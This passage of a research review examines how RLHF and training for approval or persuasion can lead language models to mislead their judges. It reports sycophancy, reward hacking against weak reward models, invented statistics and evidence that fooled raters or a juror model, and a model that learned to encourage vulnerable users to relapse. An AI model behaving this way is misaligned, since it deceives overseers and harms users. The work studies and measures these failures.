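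Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dispute the idea that raters generally reward flattery, because agreement is appropriate when the user is right. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges on about 92% of test cases. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

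| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally | Less | More agreeable answer wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and say it is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Their Chatbot Arena figures fit the second claim poorly, because the more agreeable answer led by 14 points when the user made a valid factual claim but by 23 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. For the same kind of invalid claim, the more agreeable answer led by 3 points in HH-RLHF and trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment.

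The three projects asked people to do different things, which may explain the variation. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own questions. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that preference for agreement is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because the rater then shares the user's mistake. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but nobody has isolated the effect by changing only who does the rating.

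Sharma and colleagues did test raters who had not written the prompts. For each of 266 misconceptions, they paired a persuasive answer that endorsed it with an answer that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Even independent raters can therefore prefer a false answer when they don't know enough to reject it.

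### From the raters to the reward model

A small bias among raters can become a larger one in a reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness. They then compared the scores of four reward models with the choices of three people for each pair of answers. Across features, exaggeration correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

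The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54% of the time. When only one used lists or similar structure, they chose it 66% of the time. People may have preferred those answers for other reasons, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon or structure itself, even in answers where those reasons are missing.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer stated bluntly above the same answer with a hedge. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions where they had ranked the right answer first without the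 suggestion.

Attempts to remove a bias can overshoot. An older model in the test rewarded long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent this, penalised correct answers for being long. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing the corresponding direction from the model's internal activations. The same method failed for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

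Reward models can also score far more answers than people could read, and their biases affect which ones are chosen. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers for each of 266 misconceptions and used a reward model to pick the best one, which took over a million scores. Their crowdworkers gave only five judgments on each pair of answers.

Shapira and colleagues work out when this kind of selection increases sycophancy. In the idealised form of RLHF with a KL penalty, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β the price of moving away, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let p be the original share of answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among those answers and m₀ the average among the rest. The share then changes by

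Δp = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

This is the covariance term of the Price equation, with e^(r/β) as the number of copies. Sycophancy rises if m₁ > m₀ and falls if m₁ < m₀. To test this, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts in which the user was wrong. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

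Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident in the truth, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But this protection weakens with stronger training, which corresponds to a lower β. Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. With β at 0.5, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 10% to 45%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. With β at 0.1, training raises it from 0.1% to 96%.

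### How the two tasks differ

These raters and the people who judged fakes share the weakness of relying on features that are easy to see, but their tasks differ in ways that affect what selection does.

| | Spotting fakes | Rating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the flaw go away? | No, a fake stays fake | Yes, a wrong answer can become right |
| Usual question | Is this real or fake? | Which of these two is better? |
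| Evidence | Mostly the item itself | The answer, plus anything the rater has time to look up |
| What a vote shows | What the viewer believes | What the rater prefers, for any reason |
| Who applies the judgment | Usually people | Usually a reward model |

Choosing between two answers gives weak cues more influence. Someone checking two pictures for fakes can call both real, but a rater who sees nothing wrong with two answers still has to pick one, and may pick the more confident or the longer one. *SciArena* let its researchers vote that both answers were bad, and they did so 587 times. The standard formula for fitting a reward model cannot use those votes, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. If both answers are wrong, the reward model can learn from the comparison which style people prefer, but not that both were wrong.

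A vote for a false answer also doesn't prove that it fooled anyone. Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments, scored sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time, but usually below corrections that included an explanation. A person might recognise that a one-line correction is true and still prefer a fuller, friendlier answer. Preference rates therefore cannot replace a miss rate, which requires asking raters whether each answer is correct.

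Raters have an advantage over most viewers of fakes when they can look things up. A rater who doubts a date, for example, can search for it. This requires time, access and a reason to doubt.

### Four conditions for correction

Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened, and a model answers, "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1859." Work on the canal began that year, but it opened in 1869. A rater with no time to check marks the answer down for sounding unsure. After training, the model might pass by answering, "It opened in 1869," which would be correction. It might also pass with "It opened in 1859, after Ferdinand de Lesseps won the concession to build it." This would be cue loss, because the date is still wrong, but the hesitation has gone and a true detail makes the answer sound well informed. Four conditions decide which of these is more likely.

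**The model must be able to produce the true answer.** If it never gives 1869, selecting among its answers can't find it. Sharma and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which they instructed a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 answers per misconception. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth still ended up with sycophantic answers to about 25% of the hardest misconceptions.

**Whether the judge has the information to check the answer.** In that experiment, about 75% of the answers the Claude 2 reward model selected for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available and the reward model did not select it. In the canal example, one search would rule out 1859. A rater who checks will choose 1869 whenever it is one of the two answers, but must still choose between wrong answers when it isn't.

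If the model already gives 1869 fairly often, training can make that answer more common. Otherwise, training will probably change the model's tone before it corrects the date, because learning the date improves one answer, while dropping "I'm not certain" raises the model's score on every question where raters dislike hesitation. Once the confident wrong answer passes as often as the right one, the raters' votes no longer favor correcting the date.

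A rater who later discovers that an answer gave the wrong date may start to check dates, and the rater's new comparisons can train the next reward model to favour correct ones. Until developers replace the old reward model, it keeps rewarding the wrong date when an answer states it confidently. A change in the judge helps only if the judge gets better at recognising what is true. Some of the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests had replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias against them.

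### What carries over from fakes to RLHF

The experiments on fakes suggest that people rely on a few cues, some of them mistaken. The flaws left in the curated images also suggest that selection tends to remove the faults people notice before the ones they don't. With RLHF, hesitation, thin detail and missing references should therefore disappear from AI answers sooner than errors that take knowledge or a search to find.

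We can't use those experiments to estimate how often RLHF removes the cues that give away a wrong answer instead of correcting it, because correction was impossible in them. Applying their rates to RLHF would mean assuming that a model can never learn the right answer. Wen and colleagues set out to measure the effect of RLHF on a language model directly.

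## Does RLHF teach models to mislead their raters?

Wen and colleagues presented the most direct test of this question at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They trained language models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after the training, on questions with known solutions. Other researchers had already made models mislead people by instructing or training them to do so. Wen and colleagues tested whether models also learn to mislead people when nobody intends it, and reported that they do "under a standard RLHF pipeline", though critics have since disputed whether the pipeline was standard.

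### Tasks, raters and rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues cut each question to two choices, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic exercises. Each exercise had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

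The researchers used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first fine-tuned both to imitate existing answers, and these versions are the "before" in each comparison.

The reading raters were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. The programming raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct on a five-step scale, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as rejection.

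The experiment used three training rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific.** A reward model learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. An earlier study had collected these verdicts without a time limit.
- **Reading, general.** A reward model learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena, on whatever its visitors had asked.
- **Programming.** There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its exercise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed.

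The programming reward involved no human feedback during training, but it correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater and another. The full set of tests correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

### What the raters accepted

For each comparison, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions. The two versions of the model were both right or both wrong on 200 of them, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to match the full set of questions. The miss rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, probably about 100 per comparison, so that a change in the difficulty of the questions can't be mistaken for a change in the answers.

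| Training reward | Approval | Rater error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses the result, reports a fall of 1.8 points for the general reward model.

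Both reading rows use the same starting model, so the gap between 41.0% and 46.7% roughly shows how much these rates depend on the sample of questions and raters. The increases after training are several times larger than that gap. Between 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading comparisons made more errors after RLHF, as did 90% in programming. With only ten programmers, the programming result was barely significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.049).

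A higher miss rate could mean only that raters had become more lenient. The approval and error figures make this unlikely. An error is either a wrong output that a rater approved or a right one that a rater rejected, so

change in (right and approved) = ½ × (change in approval − change in errors + change in correctness).

For the general reward model, this is ½ × (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8), or 0.1 points. The other 9.3 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. In programming, if correctness stayed the same, nearly all of the extra approval also went to wrong programs. More lenient raters would have accepted more correct outputs too.

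Raters did even worse with the task-specific reward model and were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-choice questions. If about half of the answers were right, as in the general setting, then raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This would be reversal, though Wen and colleagues don't describe it that way and the sample is small.

Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the results. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

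Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and on a subset of 160 questions the miss rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The large increase in misses therefore came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself, at least in this setup.

### How the outputs changed

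Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments often had obvious flaws. In one example, it started by defending choice A and ended by defending B. It also invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer. For a question about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

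Removing a contradiction from an answer that is still wrong is cue loss. The invented statistics add the kind of false sign of truth that reversal requires.

The programs changed in three ways:

- **They passed the raters' own tests.** Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five. One of these passed only 26.8% of the exercise's real tests, while the starting model's program, which raters caught, had passed 58.3%.
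- **They contained fewer familiar mistakes.** Raters often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual input, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model wrote less code of this kind.
- **They were harder to read.** Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied more on tests.

Stopping a program from crashing on unusual input fixes a real flaw, so it is a small correction. But when the rater is judging whether the whole program is correct, it is still cue loss, because the program remains wrong and the rater has one fewer sign of that. The same is true of getting the program to pass simple tests. Tangled code hides the error from the rater, like the robot hand in front of the camera.

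The training reward depended only on two tests, though, so a clear program that passed them scored as well as a confusing one. The code must have become less readable as a by-product of something else, which makes the change poor evidence that the model learned to hide errors from readers.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared. It did little better than chance on the programs written after RLHF. A method's success at detecting deliberately trained deception is therefore weak evidence that it will also find errors that look correct.

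### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment gave the model little chance of being right. They published the critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and then in the ICLR 2026 blog post track. They had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback and found the problems while rerunning the code.

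Their rerun reproduced the training curves: reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B on 88.5% of questions. When the right answer is equally likely to be A or B, a model that always picks B is right half the time, regardless of the input.

The cause seemed to be the code, which cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge here, since it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.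 But the standard was strict, because a model can sometimes make a good guess from less information.

The reward models had even less information. Their input included the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot.

Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these limits. A table in its appendix does leave the story out of the inputs it lists for the task-specific reward model. But the table also leaves the story out of the inputs for the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could not have learned from the table that the reward model received none.

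To test whether the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward model setting with three changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2, which is limited to 4,096 tokens, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts to have the model reason before answering and to instruct the reward model to judge correctness. The new prompts also describe a checker that marks which quotations match the story word for word. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again gave the model shortened stories and the reward model no story.

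| Run | Story | Model and prompts | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | shortened | Llama 2, original prompts | about 52% to about 50% |
| Full text | complete | Llama 3.1, new prompts | 49% to 72% |
| Shortened text | shortened | Llama 3.1, new prompts | stayed near 50% |

With the full text, reward and accuracy rose together. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original result probably depends on an unrealistic setup, and that the effects Wen and colleagues measured are much larger than ordinary RLHF would produce.

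The rise from 49% to 72% shows that training can improve accuracy when both sides can read the story, but it may overstate how much the model learned about finding true answers. The model initially did no better than guessing, even though it had the full text. Chandna and colleagues attribute this mostly to limited fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Early in training, the model also ran out of space before answering some questions, and their training curve starts at only 36%. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from finishing answers and using a reading ability the model already had.

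The critique also has larger limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and no people judged the new outputs, so nobody knows whether the retrained model would mislead raters more or less than before. The full-text run also changed several things at once. They acknowledge all of this and cite their small computing budget, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has done so in products trained on user feedback.

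Chandna and colleagues have a weaker case against the programming result. The code cut off the exercise description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The length limit could have led the model to write denser code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of the effect.

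### The reply

In the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they designed the reward models to be flawed in order to study what happens under flawed supervision. They call the trained system a "model organism", meaning a model built with a particular fault so that researchers can study it. They did not instruct the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, especially since the model later misled people whose verdicts it had never trained on.

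They also defend the setup as realistic. They say that popular training software shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power that leading laboratories can spend on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model to represent raters who have no time to check a long article, and they point out that earlier experiments on AI debate also used judges who could not read the passage.

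The point about intention is reasonable, since nobody told the model to invent statistics. The raters, who did have the story, accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that finding, only what caused it.

The reply is less convincing on realism. The raters in this experiment had three minutes with the passage and could search it for a quotation, while the reward model that stood in for them in training could not. Judges in the earlier debate experiments also had help, including a tool that verified quotations. And a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The paper had also contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with research that deliberately builds in flaws, which is hard to reconcile with calling the system a model organism.

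However, people do ask AI systems questions the systems cannot answer, and raters do judge answers they cannot check. The reading experiment is informative about those cases but doesn't show how common they are in ordinary RLHF.

### Reachable truth and an informed judge

Two of the conditions for correction set out earlier explain most of these results: the model must be able to produce the true answer, and the judge must be able to check it.

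| Experiment | Could the model reach the truth? | Could the training reward check it? | Accuracy | Raters' misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | on few questions | no | little change | up about 24 points |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | on some exercises | only through two easy tests | little change | up 18 points |
| Wen and colleagues, trained on the truth | to some extent | yes | rose | rose much less |
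| Chandna and colleagues, full text | yes | yes, to some extent | 49% to 72% | not measured |
| Chandna and colleagues, shortened text | on few questions | no, or very little | near 50% | not measured |

The reading experiment resembles the case of unanswerable questions in the earlier arithmetic, so we would expect cue loss. The result is little reason to expect cue loss where a model can find the answer and a rater can check it.

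The programming experiment is stronger evidence about RLHF in general. The starting model already solved about 35% of the exercises, and training on the full set of tests raised that share, so the model could have learned to write better programs. But those programs earned no more reward than ones that passed only the two easiest tests. Stroebl and colleagues found the same weakness when they selected code with incomplete tests. The new finding is that people with ten minutes and the freedom to write their own tests also accepted more of the wrong programs, probably because their tests resembled the ones used in training.

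The run with shortened stories does not fit this reading so well. The model still lacked the information to answer most questions, and the reward model still lacked the story. If those two gaps caused the reward hacking, it should have come back, but Chandna and colleagues report that it didn't. This result is also a problem for their own claim that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking in the simulation. The newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

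Part of the puzzle may come from how they define reward hacking, as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy. In the original setting, accuracy fell by only about two points from a level already close to guessing, so finding no fall is a small change. Cue loss can also occur without a fall in accuracy, as it did with the unanswerable questions. It could have occurred in the run with shortened stories, where accuracy stayed near chance and reward apparently still rose. Only human raters could have shown whether that run's wrong answers had become harder to reject.

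The quotation checker may also explain the result. Chandna and colleagues say the run kept their new setup except for access to the story. If the checker stayed in place, the reward model could still distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and inventing evidence would have earned less reward than in the original experiment.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with human raters. In related work, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common on a marketplace test set. Approval and misleading language rose together, but the study didn't measure whether raters became worse at telling true answers from false ones.

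The closest later test uses an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged from each problem and written solution whether the final answer was correct. They used the known right answers only as a held-out check.

In the basic version, where no other model criticised the solutions, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the truth. Greater leniency alone is unlikely to explain this, because the correlation measure counts errors on both right and wrong solutions. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy peaked at 77.3%, so the model could have gone on improving.

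Here the model could reach the correct answer, and the judge could see the whole problem. But the judge was not good enough at mathematics and solved only about 67% of the problems itself. Giving a judge all the evidence is therefore not enough if the judge makes mistakes that training can exploit. Accuracy rose at first, and those mistakes lowered it only later. The full-text reading run ended after 536 training steps with accuracy well above its starting level. In a longer run, accuracy might have kept improving, or it might also have peaked and then fallen.

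## Training for approval and persuasion

Raters in RLHF try to choose the better answer. But developers can also train a model solely on the reaction it gets, such as a change of opinion, a guilty verdict or a click on a thumbs-up button. This training favors true statements only if they get a better reaction than false ones.

Training a model for approval or persuasion can make it say false things more often, make its false statements harder to spot, or both. The largest study of AI persuasion measured how much of what the models said was false, but not how well people could spot it.

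### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Some participants talked with a model instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions, while a control group had no such conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

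They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling with a reward model. With 12 drafts, the KL divergence of the selected replies from the model's unselected replies is at most about 1.6 nats per reply, by the usual formula.

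The table shows the effect of this selection in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Models | Persuasion without selection | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, two sizes | 7.3 | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 9.8 | +0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) in one experiment, −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) in another |

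Persuasion rose by almost a third for the Llama models, while their accuracy fell slightly but clearly. The frontier models' persuasion rose much less, and their accuracy did not measurably change. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the frontier models' drafts were more alike, which would have left the reward model less to choose from.

GPT-4o with web search fact-checked 466,769 claims, scoring each from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

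The loss of accuracy looks like a side effect of making more claims. Selection added about 1.2 checkable claims to each conversation with a Llama model. Across the persuasion strategies the researchers prompted, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Participants seem to have responded to the amount of information, and models that supplied a lot of it made more mistakes.

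Hackenburg and colleagues trained for persuasion in a different way, by fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points (4.0 to 5.8), with no clear gain in persuasion. Accuracy may have improved because many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, a more accurate model.

Accuracy differed between frontier models by far more than selection ever changed it. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model. The inaccuracy rate for GPT-3.5, a much older model, was about 13 points lower. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training between the two versions, but outsiders can't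 tell whether training for approval caused the difference.

Combining every method that increased persuasion had a larger effect. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. The study is evidence that optimising for persuasion can produce more inaccurate claims. It doesn't show whether those claims became harder to spot, because nobody asked participants which claims they thought were true.

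### A juror that could not check

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a setting where the supply of true facts is fixed, unlike in a political argument, where a model can often find another true fact to support its case. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of evidence. A second model plays the juror and, after each of three rounds, rates how likely the defendant is to be guilty. If the prosecutor cites a specific fact that is in neither the list nor the description of the charge, the prosecutor has invented it.

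The prosecutors were two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief in guilt over the three rounds, plus a small bonus for using the right format. They instructed the prosecutor in its prompt to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

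A "stubborn" version of the juror started with a 10% belief in guilt. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised that belief by an average of 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by an average of 86 points, leaving the juror about 96% sure of guilt. Over the same training, inventions rose from about one per game to more than six.

The juror, a language model called Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had no way to catch these inventions because it saw the charge and the prosecutor's arguments but not the list of evidence. Its instructions warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but said that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true".

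The juror's stubbornness probably led the prosecutor to invent more evidence. The juror had instructions to discount weak or circumstantial points and require decisive, corroborated proof. A juror that demands stronger evidence but believes all of it gives the prosecutor more reason to invent some. The smaller prosecutor invented something in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral juror that started at 50%.

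Wei and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with a higher final belief in guilt, using 8,800 games and adjusting for the case, the prompt and the prosecutor model. Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations. Falsity and reward therefore rose together, and when that happens, selecting for reward makes outputs less true. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with success, but the reward did not favor them for being honest.

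This differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims were no more persuasive than other claims. The fixed list of evidence may explain the difference, because once a prosecutor has used every helpful item, the only way to add another is to make it up. Telling the juror to believe all the evidence may also have contributed, since human participants were not told to do this.

### Why the inventions became more obvious

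In one case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, tried no later than 1913, a trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed at the time.

That example fits a broader pattern. Wei and colleagues collected 100 inventions from each prosecutor at the start, middle and end of training. They showed these to the prosecutor models from all three stages, along with the real evidence, and asked whether each statement was true. Inventions became more common during training but also easier to recognise, since models from every stage wrongly accepted fewer of the late ones than of those from the start.

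In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, by contrast, wrong answers became harder to reject. The two results are compatible if selection removes only the cues that a judge acts on. Wen and colleagues' reward models had learned from people, who tend to mark down an argument that contradicts itself. The juror model was told to treat all evidence as true, so an absurd invention probably hurt the prosecutor's case no more than a plausible one. When a judge does not check claims, selection does not favor plausible falsehoods over obvious ones, so the obvious ones survive.

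The evidence for this explanation is limited. The prosecutor models found late inventions easier to recognise, but they had the evidence in front of them, and Wei and colleagues did not run the same test on the juror or on people. However, the model that played the juror also worked as the auditor, and it picked out the inventions when it had the evidence list. It could therefore recognise many of the falsehoods it accepted as a juror. People who reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them.

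The model may sometimes have made things up without recognising that it was doing so, so not every invention was necessarily a lie. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognising any given set of inventions, and they made more mistakes when asked mid-trial than when asked separately.

Even if each falsehood is easier to recognise, more of them can get past a judge who checks. Suppose a prosecutor tells one falsehood per game before training and six afterwards, while a checker's chance of catching each one rises from 50% to 80%. The average number the checker misses per game then rises from 0.5 to 1.2. But if one exposed falsehood is enough to discredit the prosecutor, and the checker's chance of catching each one is independent, the prosecutor gets caught in half of its games before training and in more than 99% afterwards. The harm from obvious falsehoods therefore depends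 on whether anyone checks and on what happens when they find one.

### What reduced the inventions, and the cost in persuasion

Wei and colleagues sorted 42 persuasion tactics into 31 acceptable ones and 11 forbidden ones, such as inventing evidence, making threats and misstating the burden of proof. Listing these in the prompt reduced forbidden tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the improvement faded once training rewarded persuasion alone. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden but still used it in its speech.

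Penalizing forbidden tactics in the reward worked better. The auditor read each game, and every forbidden tactic it found lowered the prosecutor's reward by 0.3, as much as a 30-point fall in the juror's belief would. The best results came from first fine-tuning the prosecutor on rule-abiding speeches written by GPT-5.4-mini, then training it with this penalty. The table shows the changes from before training for the smaller and larger models.

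| Training | Forbidden tactics per game | Rise in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for persuasion only | more than 25% higher | 76% and 132% larger |
| Penalty added | 56.7% and 55.3% lower | 27.3% and 26.0% larger |
| Penalty added after fine-tuning on clean speeches | 72.1% and 60.5% lower | 31.0% and 48.5% larger |

The best combination therefore kept only about 40% of the gain in persuasion. This comparison is rough because the runs with a penalty lasted twice as long and had the list of tactics in the prompt. The resulting models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did in the same games.

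Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and falsehoods were harder to remove. This may be partly because the auditor recorded only whether a tactic appeared in a game, so further falsehoods in the same game added no penalty after the first.

The same auditor measured the final results, so some of the apparent improvement could come from falsehoods it missed. The human review partly addresses this concern because it included games from penalised models partway through training. But the reviewers were grading the auditor's verdicts, which is easier than looking for falsehoods unaided and may make people too ready to agree.

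Extra training made the prosecutor models almost perfect at recognising invented evidence, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. They had no incentive to leave out invented evidence as long as including it earned a higher reward.

### Feedback from users

Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can train on the clicks. This feedback is free and plentiful, but users are rating answers to their own questions, usually before they find out whether the advice was any good. Paid raters often judge answers to someone else's question, and they usually follow instructions, which can include checking facts. Users may also reward agreement, as the preference data from Chatbot Arena suggested.

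A model also has more information about a user than about a paid rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only what works on raters on average. A conversation with a user contains clues about that person, so a model can learn to treat different people differently.

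They demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when that group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their background descriptions and encourage them to give in, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

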